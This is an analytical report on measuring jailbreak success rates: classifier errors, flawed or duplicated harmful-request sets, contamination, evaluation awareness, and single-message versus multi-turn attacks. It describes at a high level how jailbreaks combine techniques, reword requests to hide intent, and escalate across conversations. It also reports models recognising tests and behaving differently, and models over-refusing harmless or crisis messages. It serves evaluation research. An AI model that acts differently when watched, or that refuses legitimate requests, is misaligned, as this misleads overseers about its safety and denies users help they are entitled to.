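FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, applies its three-quarters rule for universal jailbreaks to one fixed attack tested on many requests, rather than to many tries at one request. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500. They tested these on four models with 360 harmful requests, divided equally among chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

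Running every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so each jailbreak was tested in up to three stages. It first had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a subject area, then on at least 12 of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 54 of all 72. GPT-5.4-mini scored each reply using three prompts, which rated how far the reply complied, how relevant it was, and how much of a list of harmful details it contained. A jailbreak counted as working on a request only if all three scores were high enough.

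Members of the team labelled 600 replies by hand to check this classifier. Its false positive rate was 2.3%, but it missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. Both error rates may be slightly too low, because the team rechecked only the labels where the classifier and the human labeller disagreed, which left any mistakes they shared uncorrected.

The three-quarters rule makes random false alarms almost irrelevant. With an FPR of 2.3% and independent errors, an ineffective jailbreak would pass even the first stage less than once in 50,000 tries. Systematic errors could still let one pass, for example if it made a model write convincing but useless answers to every request. Timm and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were accurate, but they doubt that doing so would change the comparison between models, because the differences are so large.

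Missed successes matter much more under this rule. By the inverted formula, a measured rate of 75% corresponds to a true rate of (0.75 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023), or about 98%, so the leaderboard's bar is much stricter than it looks. In biology the classifier missed 33% of successes. If a jailbreak worked on all 72 requests, the classifier would flag only about 48 of the responses, short of the 54 required. In cyber it missed 11.4%, so the same jailbreak would pass easily.

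Timm and colleagues say the misses don't affect comparisons between models, because the classifier's error rates were similar for each. That is reasonable for Grok and Gemini, where it missed 23.0% and 24.7% of successes. But the Claude and GPT models rarely produced a successful jailbreak, so there can't have been many successes from which to estimate a miss rate. Comparisons between subject areas are less reliable. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, but this may be partly because the classifier missed successes. Grok 4.3 had ten there, so the classifier must miss fewer successes for some jailbreaks than it does on average.

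The leaderboard's main measure is the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, as of mid-July 2026:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,000 |

A cost is easier to interpret than an ASR that counts an attack as successful if any of $K$ tries works, because the cost measures the effort needed directly, while the ASR depends on the choice of $K$. The costs for Claude and GPT are lower bounds because none of the 1,000 random combinations worked, but some others may. The 95% interval for the share that work reaches about 0.4%.

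The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the organisation's announcement, says they measure how hard a jailbreak is to find, not what anyone would pay for it. The figures also depend on how the attacker searches. Of the 500 jailbreaks the red teamer designed, 231 were universal on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 385 on Grok 4.5, so someone with that experience would need only one or two tries on Grok instead of about 16.

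## How the result depends on the instruction set

The calculations in the last section take the instructions as given. But the attack success rate (ASR) will be misleading if the instructions don't test what the tester thinks they do, even with a perfect classifier and a fair rule for counting tries.

### Requests that aren't harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues inspected the 160 "harmful" requests used in the comparison of 17 jailbreaks discussed earlier. Chu and colleagues had written ten for each of 16 categories, which they drew from the usage policies of Google, OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Even without a jailbreak, the ASR was 31% for Llama 2 7B Chat and 52% for Vicuna 7B, and it reached 80% to 94% in some categories, including adult content. Many of the requests turned out to be harmless, so rates that high don't necessarily mean that the models were very unsafe. One request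 was a question about how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work, and answering it wouldn't violate the policies under any reasonable reading.

Chu and colleagues reported that jailbreaks had their highest ASR in the category on political activities, over 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly forbids some of these uses. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in this category with the policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and would clearly not have broken it for two.

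Much of the trouble comes from how the requests are phrased. Seven of the ten begin with "Can you", so a model can truthfully answer yes without doing the task. One request was whether Llama 3 could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups. It responded with an offer to help and a question about which groups. It also treated the request as one about marketing, because the request never mentions politics. Another request was for a series of campaign emails, and two of the three short examples Llama 3 wrote were from a company. Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation.

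Suppose a model refuses that one request and answers the other nine. A classifier that checks only for compliance would report an ASR of 90% for the category, although the model refused the only request it clearly had to refuse. A model that refused all ten would get a perfect score, partly by withholding at least two legitimate answers. In both cases the classifier would have correctly identified compliance, so a more accurate one wouldn't change the scores.

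The borderline verdicts are debatable, and several depend on whether general advice to a human campaigner counts as "facilitating" political campaigning, which the policy also forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues published a request-by-request review only for political activities, so it is unclear how far the overall rates of 31% and 52% would fall without the harmless requests.

For some sensitive messages, refusing is the wrong response. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation tests whether the model did the right thing, given a specific input. Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, quotes the company on suicide and self-harm: "When a user is in crisis, simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure." If an instruction set includes messages from people in crisis and the tester counts every refusal as safe, a model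 that refuses every message gets the best score.

### Near-copies and the effective sample size

An instruction set can also contain far fewer different tests than its size suggests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of requests in AdvBench and counted a request as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other request reached a chosen threshold. Over 45% of the 520 requests were near-identical to another at a threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were almost exact copies at 0.99.

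At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates than AdvBench, at 16% of its requests at that threshold. Part of the gap between AdvBench and GSM8K is probably due to format, because AdvBench requests are mostly one-sentence commands, while maths problems are short stories with different people and objects. Format is a much weaker explanation for the matches at 0.95 and above.

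Near-copies make a rate less precise because a model will usually treat them alike. The formula used earlier for judges with correlated errors also works here. If $n$ instructions fall into clusters of $m$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdicts within a cluster, the set carries about as much information as

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent instructions. For 520 instructions in clusters of four with a correlation of 0.8, this gives 520 / 3.4, or about 153. An ASR of 10% would then have a 95% margin of error of about 4.8 percentage points, instead of the 2.6 points that a tester would calculate from 520 independent instructions. The cluster size and correlation here are only illustrative. A tester can estimate the real values by grouping similar requests and checking how often their verdicts agree.

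Duplication also changes the weight of each harm. If 20 of the 520 requests are versions of one request, a model that fails on all 20 gets an ASR of 3.8% from a single weakness. A model with ten separate weaknesses, each tested by one request, would get only 1.9%. Golchin and Wetter warn that duplicates make models look safer than they are, which is true if the model refuses the repeated requests, but a model that answers them will look worse.

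A tester can remove near-copies of instructions, or average the verdicts within each cluster of near-copies so that each cluster counts once. Keeping the copies is reasonable when testing whether small changes in wording affect a model's refusals. In that case, the tester should calculate the confidence interval with each cluster as one unit, for example by resampling whole clusters.

### Wording that gives the request away

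Many requests in these sets state their bad intent openly. Golchin and Wetter found that the most common phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench include "steal sensitive information", "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught". They argue that real attackers rarely incriminate themselves like this, so the sets may mainly test whether a model recognises alarming words. After they reworded the requests to remove such language, they used a language model to judge the replies. On AdvBench, the mean attack success rate (ASR) across ten models was 3.86% before the rewording and 87.54% after it. The HarmBench requests showed a similar jump, with a mean of 10.55% in their original wording and 79.10% once reworded.

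Random false alarms are unlikely to explain a rise that large. Even if the judge had a false positive rate (FPR) of 30% and missed nothing, the true rate on the reworded AdvBench would be about 82% by the inverted error formula. But nearly every judge gave high harm scores to the faked weapons answers discussed earlier, so a judge can be wrong about almost all replies of one kind. The rewording may also have made some requests less harmful, although it is meant to keep the intent and every relevant detail. People would have to read both the reworded requests and the replies to determine how much of the rise is real.

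The claim about real attackers is also hard to check without a sample of real attempts at misuse. Some people do ask for harmful things bluntly, and a model should refuse them. A low ASR on AdvBench is useful evidence about how a model handles blunt requests, but it provides little evidence about requests that hide their purpose. Diao and colleagues' results are consistent with this: their models recognised StrongREJECT's blunt questions as harmful far more often than AutoRed's instructions.

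A tester can find out whether a model is only reacting to alarming words by including harmless requests that use the same words.

### The mix of harms

An overall ASR is an average across kinds of harm, and the proportions in the set are the weights. Suppose model A gives unsafe replies to 10% of requests about weapons and 30% of requests for misinformation. Model B does so for 20% and 10%. Here are their overall rates on sets with different shares of weapons requests, assuming a perfect classifier:

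| Share of weapons requests | Model A | Model B | Safer on this set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14% | 18% | A |
| 50% | 20% | 15% | B |
| 20% | 26% | 12% | B |

The models are the same in every row. Model A looks safer when weapons requests make up more than two thirds of the set, and model B looks safer when they make up less. Adding more instructions of the same kinds would narrow the confidence intervals but wouldn't show which model is safer, because that depends on how much each harm should count.

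The classifier can change the ranking again. Suppose it has no false alarms but catches 90% of unsafe weapons replies and only 30% of unsafe misinformation replies. On the evenly mixed set, the measured rates are

$$A:\; 0.5(0.10\times 0.90)+0.5(0.30\times 0.30)=9\%$$

$$B:\; 0.5(0.20\times 0.90)+0.5(0.10\times 0.30)=10.5\%$$

Model B is safer on this set, with a failure rate of 15% to A's 20%, but the classifier ranks A as safer. It misses most of A's failures because they are mostly misinformation. This is plausible, since most of the Llama-3 successes that the HarmBench classifier missed in Wan and colleagues' experiment were replies to requests for misinformation. The classifier in this example gives model A 9% whatever the mix of requests, and it moves the point where the ranking flips from 67% weapons requests to 40%. Any set with between 40% and 67% weapons requests will put the wrong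 model first.

The example also shows how a classifier can end up with different error rates on two models. Within each kind of harm, it treats A and B identically. But it catches 45% of all A's unsafe replies and 70% of all B's, because the two models fail in different areas. A tester who corrects both overall rates with one pooled true positive rate (TPR) will keep the wrong ranking. Correcting each category separately and then combining the results avoids this:

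$$\hat{\alpha}=\sum_c w_c\,\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_c-\mathrm{FPR}_c}{\mathrm{TPR}_c-\mathrm{FPR}_c}$$

Here $w_c$ is the weight of category $c$, and the weights sum to 1. In the example, this recovers the true 20% and 15%. But the tester needs human labels for every category, and the TPR estimate is poor for any category with few unsafe replies.

The weight given to each category need not match its share of the instruction set. Someone estimating how often users will get unsafe replies could take weights from real traffic, while someone worried about mass casualties could give weapons nearly all the weight. Publishing the rate of unsafe replies for each category lets readers apply their own weights.

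Models fail more often in some categories than in others. Cisco's *proprietary problems* (2026), which tested 15 commercial models, found that single-prompt failures were concentrated, and that the leading content types were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. A set with many profanity requests could therefore have a high overall ASR even if the models didn't help with anything dangerous.

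A higher ASR for hate speech than for crime does not necessarily mean that a model is more vulnerable to hate speech, although people often read it that way. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nobody calibrates the difficulty of requests across categories, so one category's requests may be much harder than the other's. They consider the comparison reasonable if each category's requests reflect what people send to a deployed system, because the rates then describe how often each kind of failure happens in real use.

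Each category often has few requests as well. If 8 of a category's 10 requests succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 49% to 94%, so a ranking of 16 such categories would mostly reflect chance.

### Sets that are too easy or too hard

Current models refuse nearly everything in some of the older sets, so these sets are no longer useful for comparing them. Before any rewording, Golchin and Wetter's ten models gave unsafe replies to an average of less than 4% of the instructions in both AdvBench and StrongREJECT. If one model's true rate is 0.5% and another's is 1%, a tester using a set of 520 instructions would expect two or three unsafe replies from the first and about five from the second. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take roughly 4,700 independent instructions for each model. A classifier with an FPR of 1% would also add about five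 false alarms per 520 replies, about as many as the second model's real failures.

A model that gives no unsafe replies to 520 independent instructions could still have a true unsafe rate as high as about 0.6% on instructions of that kind, using the usual 95% bound of 3 divided by the sample size. If near-copies reduce the effective sample to 153, the bound rises to about 2%.

Developers can respond by writing harder requests. In one of its system cards, the safety reports that come with new models, Anthropic adds an experimental set of harder requests to its ordinary single-message tests. The set includes both violative and benign requests, so it can also show over-refusal.

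A set can also be so hard that almost every model fails. Golchin and Wetter's rewording, with repeated revisions, reached an ASR of 90% to 100% on every model they studied. This shows that the models share a weakness, but the rates are too close together to rank them well. A set separates models best when their rates fall well between the extremes, and sets that do this now will stop doing so as models change.

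Harder requests are also more likely to be ambiguous. Few people would dispute that a blunt request for a bomb recipe is unsafe to answer, but a careful question from someone who claims to be a safety engineer may have a legitimate answer. Using harder requests therefore brings back the first problem in this section, unless experts check that a full answer would do harm.

### Training on the test

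Once an instruction set is public, its requests can end up in a model's training data. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a hypothetical tester who runs the same benchmark on two versions of a system without knowing that the developers trained the newer version on it. The comparison is invalid even though the procedure was the same both times.

Suppose two versions of a model both give unsafe replies to 10% of new requests, but the newer one learned during training to refuse half the requests in the instruction set. Its ASR on that set would drop to 5%, so it would look twice as safe. This is a particular worry for claims of progress, because when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built".

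This can happen without exact copies. As in Diao and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment, developers who train a model to refuse AdvBench-style requests may improve it mostly on that style, even if they never use AdvBench. Such training isn't cheating and may make the model safer, but probably by less than a test in the same style suggests.

Business Standard reports that Anthropic recommends new and varied test data to reduce this risk. A tester can also check for contamination by writing fresh requests in the same categories and comparing the rates. If a new model does much better on the public requests than on the fresh ones, it may have trained on the public ones, but the fresh ones might also be harder. Testing models that predate the public set on both sets helps distinguish these explanations, because those models can't have trained on it. A set like FORTRESS, which keeps about half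 of its requests private, already allows this kind of comparison.

Outsiders can't check private requests for the mislabelled items and near-copies that they have found in public sets, and every test of a hosted model sends the requests to the company that runs it. Replacing some of the requests at each round would limit this leakage, but a change in the ASR could then come from the new requests, so the tester would have to run the older models on them too.

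### Models that recognise a test

A model can also recognise that it is being tested even if it has not seen the requests before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that this "evaluation awareness" may be more common than the company believes. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic found its models sometimes recognised evaluations and changed their behaviour.

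Recognising instructions as tests could greatly change a model's ASR. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 10% of the requests it classifies as real and refuses all those it classifies as tests. If it classifies a share $r$ of the instructions as tests, its ASR will be $0.10(1-r)$. A model that recognises 60% of them will have an ASR of 4%, and one that recognises 20% will have an ASR of 8%, although the two would be equally unsafe in ordinary use. Recognising tests could also raise the ASR if a model complied more readily because it inferred that nobody would act on the answer.

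Nobody can yet correct a published rate for the effect of evaluation awareness. Kumari reports that Anthropic considers its own methods of measuring evaluation awareness imperfect. Much of the evidence also comes from a different kind of test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models acting as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. They also studied how readily the models distinguish an evaluation from real deployment and how well they can do so. A single blunt request gives a model fewer clues than a simulated workplace does, but the model may not need many, because few real users write requests that look like a line from AdvBench.

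More realistic tests should reduce the problem. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) updates a tool that has one model test another in varied scenarios, with changes intended to make those scenarios more realistic. A set of written instructions could similarly copy the length, tone and context of real messages. This would also help with the giveaway wording, since a phrase that reveals harmful intent may reveal the test too.

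### Results in one language

The sets in this report are mostly in English, and a rate measured in English may not hold in another language. Earlier research found that translating a request into a language with little training data could get it past a model's safeguards. Petersen, in *How Attackers Persuade AI Agents to Break the Rules*, describes a 2026 study in which researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, expected the same result. They tested AI agents on 176 harmful tasks but found very similar completion rates across seven languages.

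That result is encouraging for anyone who can test in only one language, but it covers agents that complete tasks over several messages. A chatbot that only writes text could still be less safe in some languages.

A fair comparison between languages requires both translated instructions and a classifier that works in each language. Suppose a model gives unsafe replies 10% of the time in both English and another language, and the classifier catches 90% of them in English but only 50% in the other. With no false alarms, the measured attack success rates would be 9% and 5%, so the model would look safer in the other language.

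The definition of harm may need adapting as well. Chouldechova and colleagues use the example of toxic speech in Canada, where English and French are official languages. A fair comparison needs one definition broad enough to cover toxic speech in both contexts, but different procedures for finding it. The same list of requests and phrases would measure different things in each context.

### One message or a conversation

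Almost all the sets discussed so far test a model with one message at a time. Anthropic argued against relying on such tests in its paper of November 13, 2026. Ryan reports that Anthropic objects to them because people get harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model may respond well to the first message and badly by the fifth.

Business Standard describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam, in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together they show that the user means to target vulnerable people. A single-message test would have to either put the whole plan in one request, which is easier to refuse, or test each question separately, without the context that shows the user's intent. Anthropic therefore recommends judging the whole conversation and failing the model if any of its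 replies is inappropriate.

The same limit applies to the political requests that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed. Llama 3 responded to some of them by asking for more detail, which isn't a violation. It might have written the forbidden material in its next reply, but a single-message test doesn't include that reply.

Cisco's study gives an idea of how much results differ between single prompts and multi-turn attacks. Cisco sent each of 15 models 2,006 single prompts, and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks across 1,456 conversations in total. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), attack success rates for Anthropic's Claude models rose from the low single digits to between 11% and 16% when the attacker could adapt. The rate for GPT-5.4 rose about ninefold to nearly 25%, and the rate for Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18%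 to 73%.

The order of the models changed too. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high ASR on single prompts but the lowest of all in conversations, 7.89%. The gap between that and Claude's 11% could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that Nova is safer in conversations. If the conversations were spread evenly, each model had only about 97 of them, containing some 466 attacks, and attacks within one conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together. The rise for Gemini is far too large to be chance.

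All three Nova models did better in conversations than on single prompts. Giving the attacker extra messages could hardly have made a model safer if both tests had begun with the same requests, so the conversations probably opened more mildly or pursued different harms. Some of the gap between the two rates, in either direction, may therefore come from what the attackers asked for rather than the number of messages. Cisco sells security products, so it has some interest in showing that models need protection, but this doesn't explain why some models did better in conversations.

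The mix of attack strategies affects the result, as the mix of harms does. Cisco's multi-turn attacks fell mainly into five families, including role-play, splitting a request into parts and gradual escalation. Cisco reports that within each family, the most and least exposed models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. A set with more role-play and less gradual escalation could change the models' ranking.

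The EPFL researchers found a smaller effect with STING, their system for testing agents. It plans a series of harmless-looking steps towards a harmful goal and adapts them during the conversation. Petersen reports that these attacks consistently succeeded more often than single prompts, and about twice as often for some models. The twofold and ninefold increases don't necessarily conflict. A model that already fails on 30% of single prompts can't fail nine times as often, and the two studies used different tasks, attackers and measures of success.

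Conversations also make it harder to compare models fairly. In the method that Business Standard describes, another model plays the user and responds to whatever the target says. The target's replies therefore influence the instructions it gets, so no two models take exactly the same test. The conversation can also differ each time the same model is tested, so the tester needs several runs. The result depends partly on the simulated user's skill, and a better one could raise the ASR of every target.

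Failing a whole conversation for one bad reply also gives the classifier more chances to raise a false alarm, as does failing a model if any of many tries gets a bad reply. Longer conversations would therefore make a model look worse even if its behaviour didn't change. STING partly addresses the effect of length by measuring how quickly an attack succeeds as well as whether it does. A tester can similarly report the share of conversations that have failed after one, five and ten messages, which also shows how much a single-message test would have missed.
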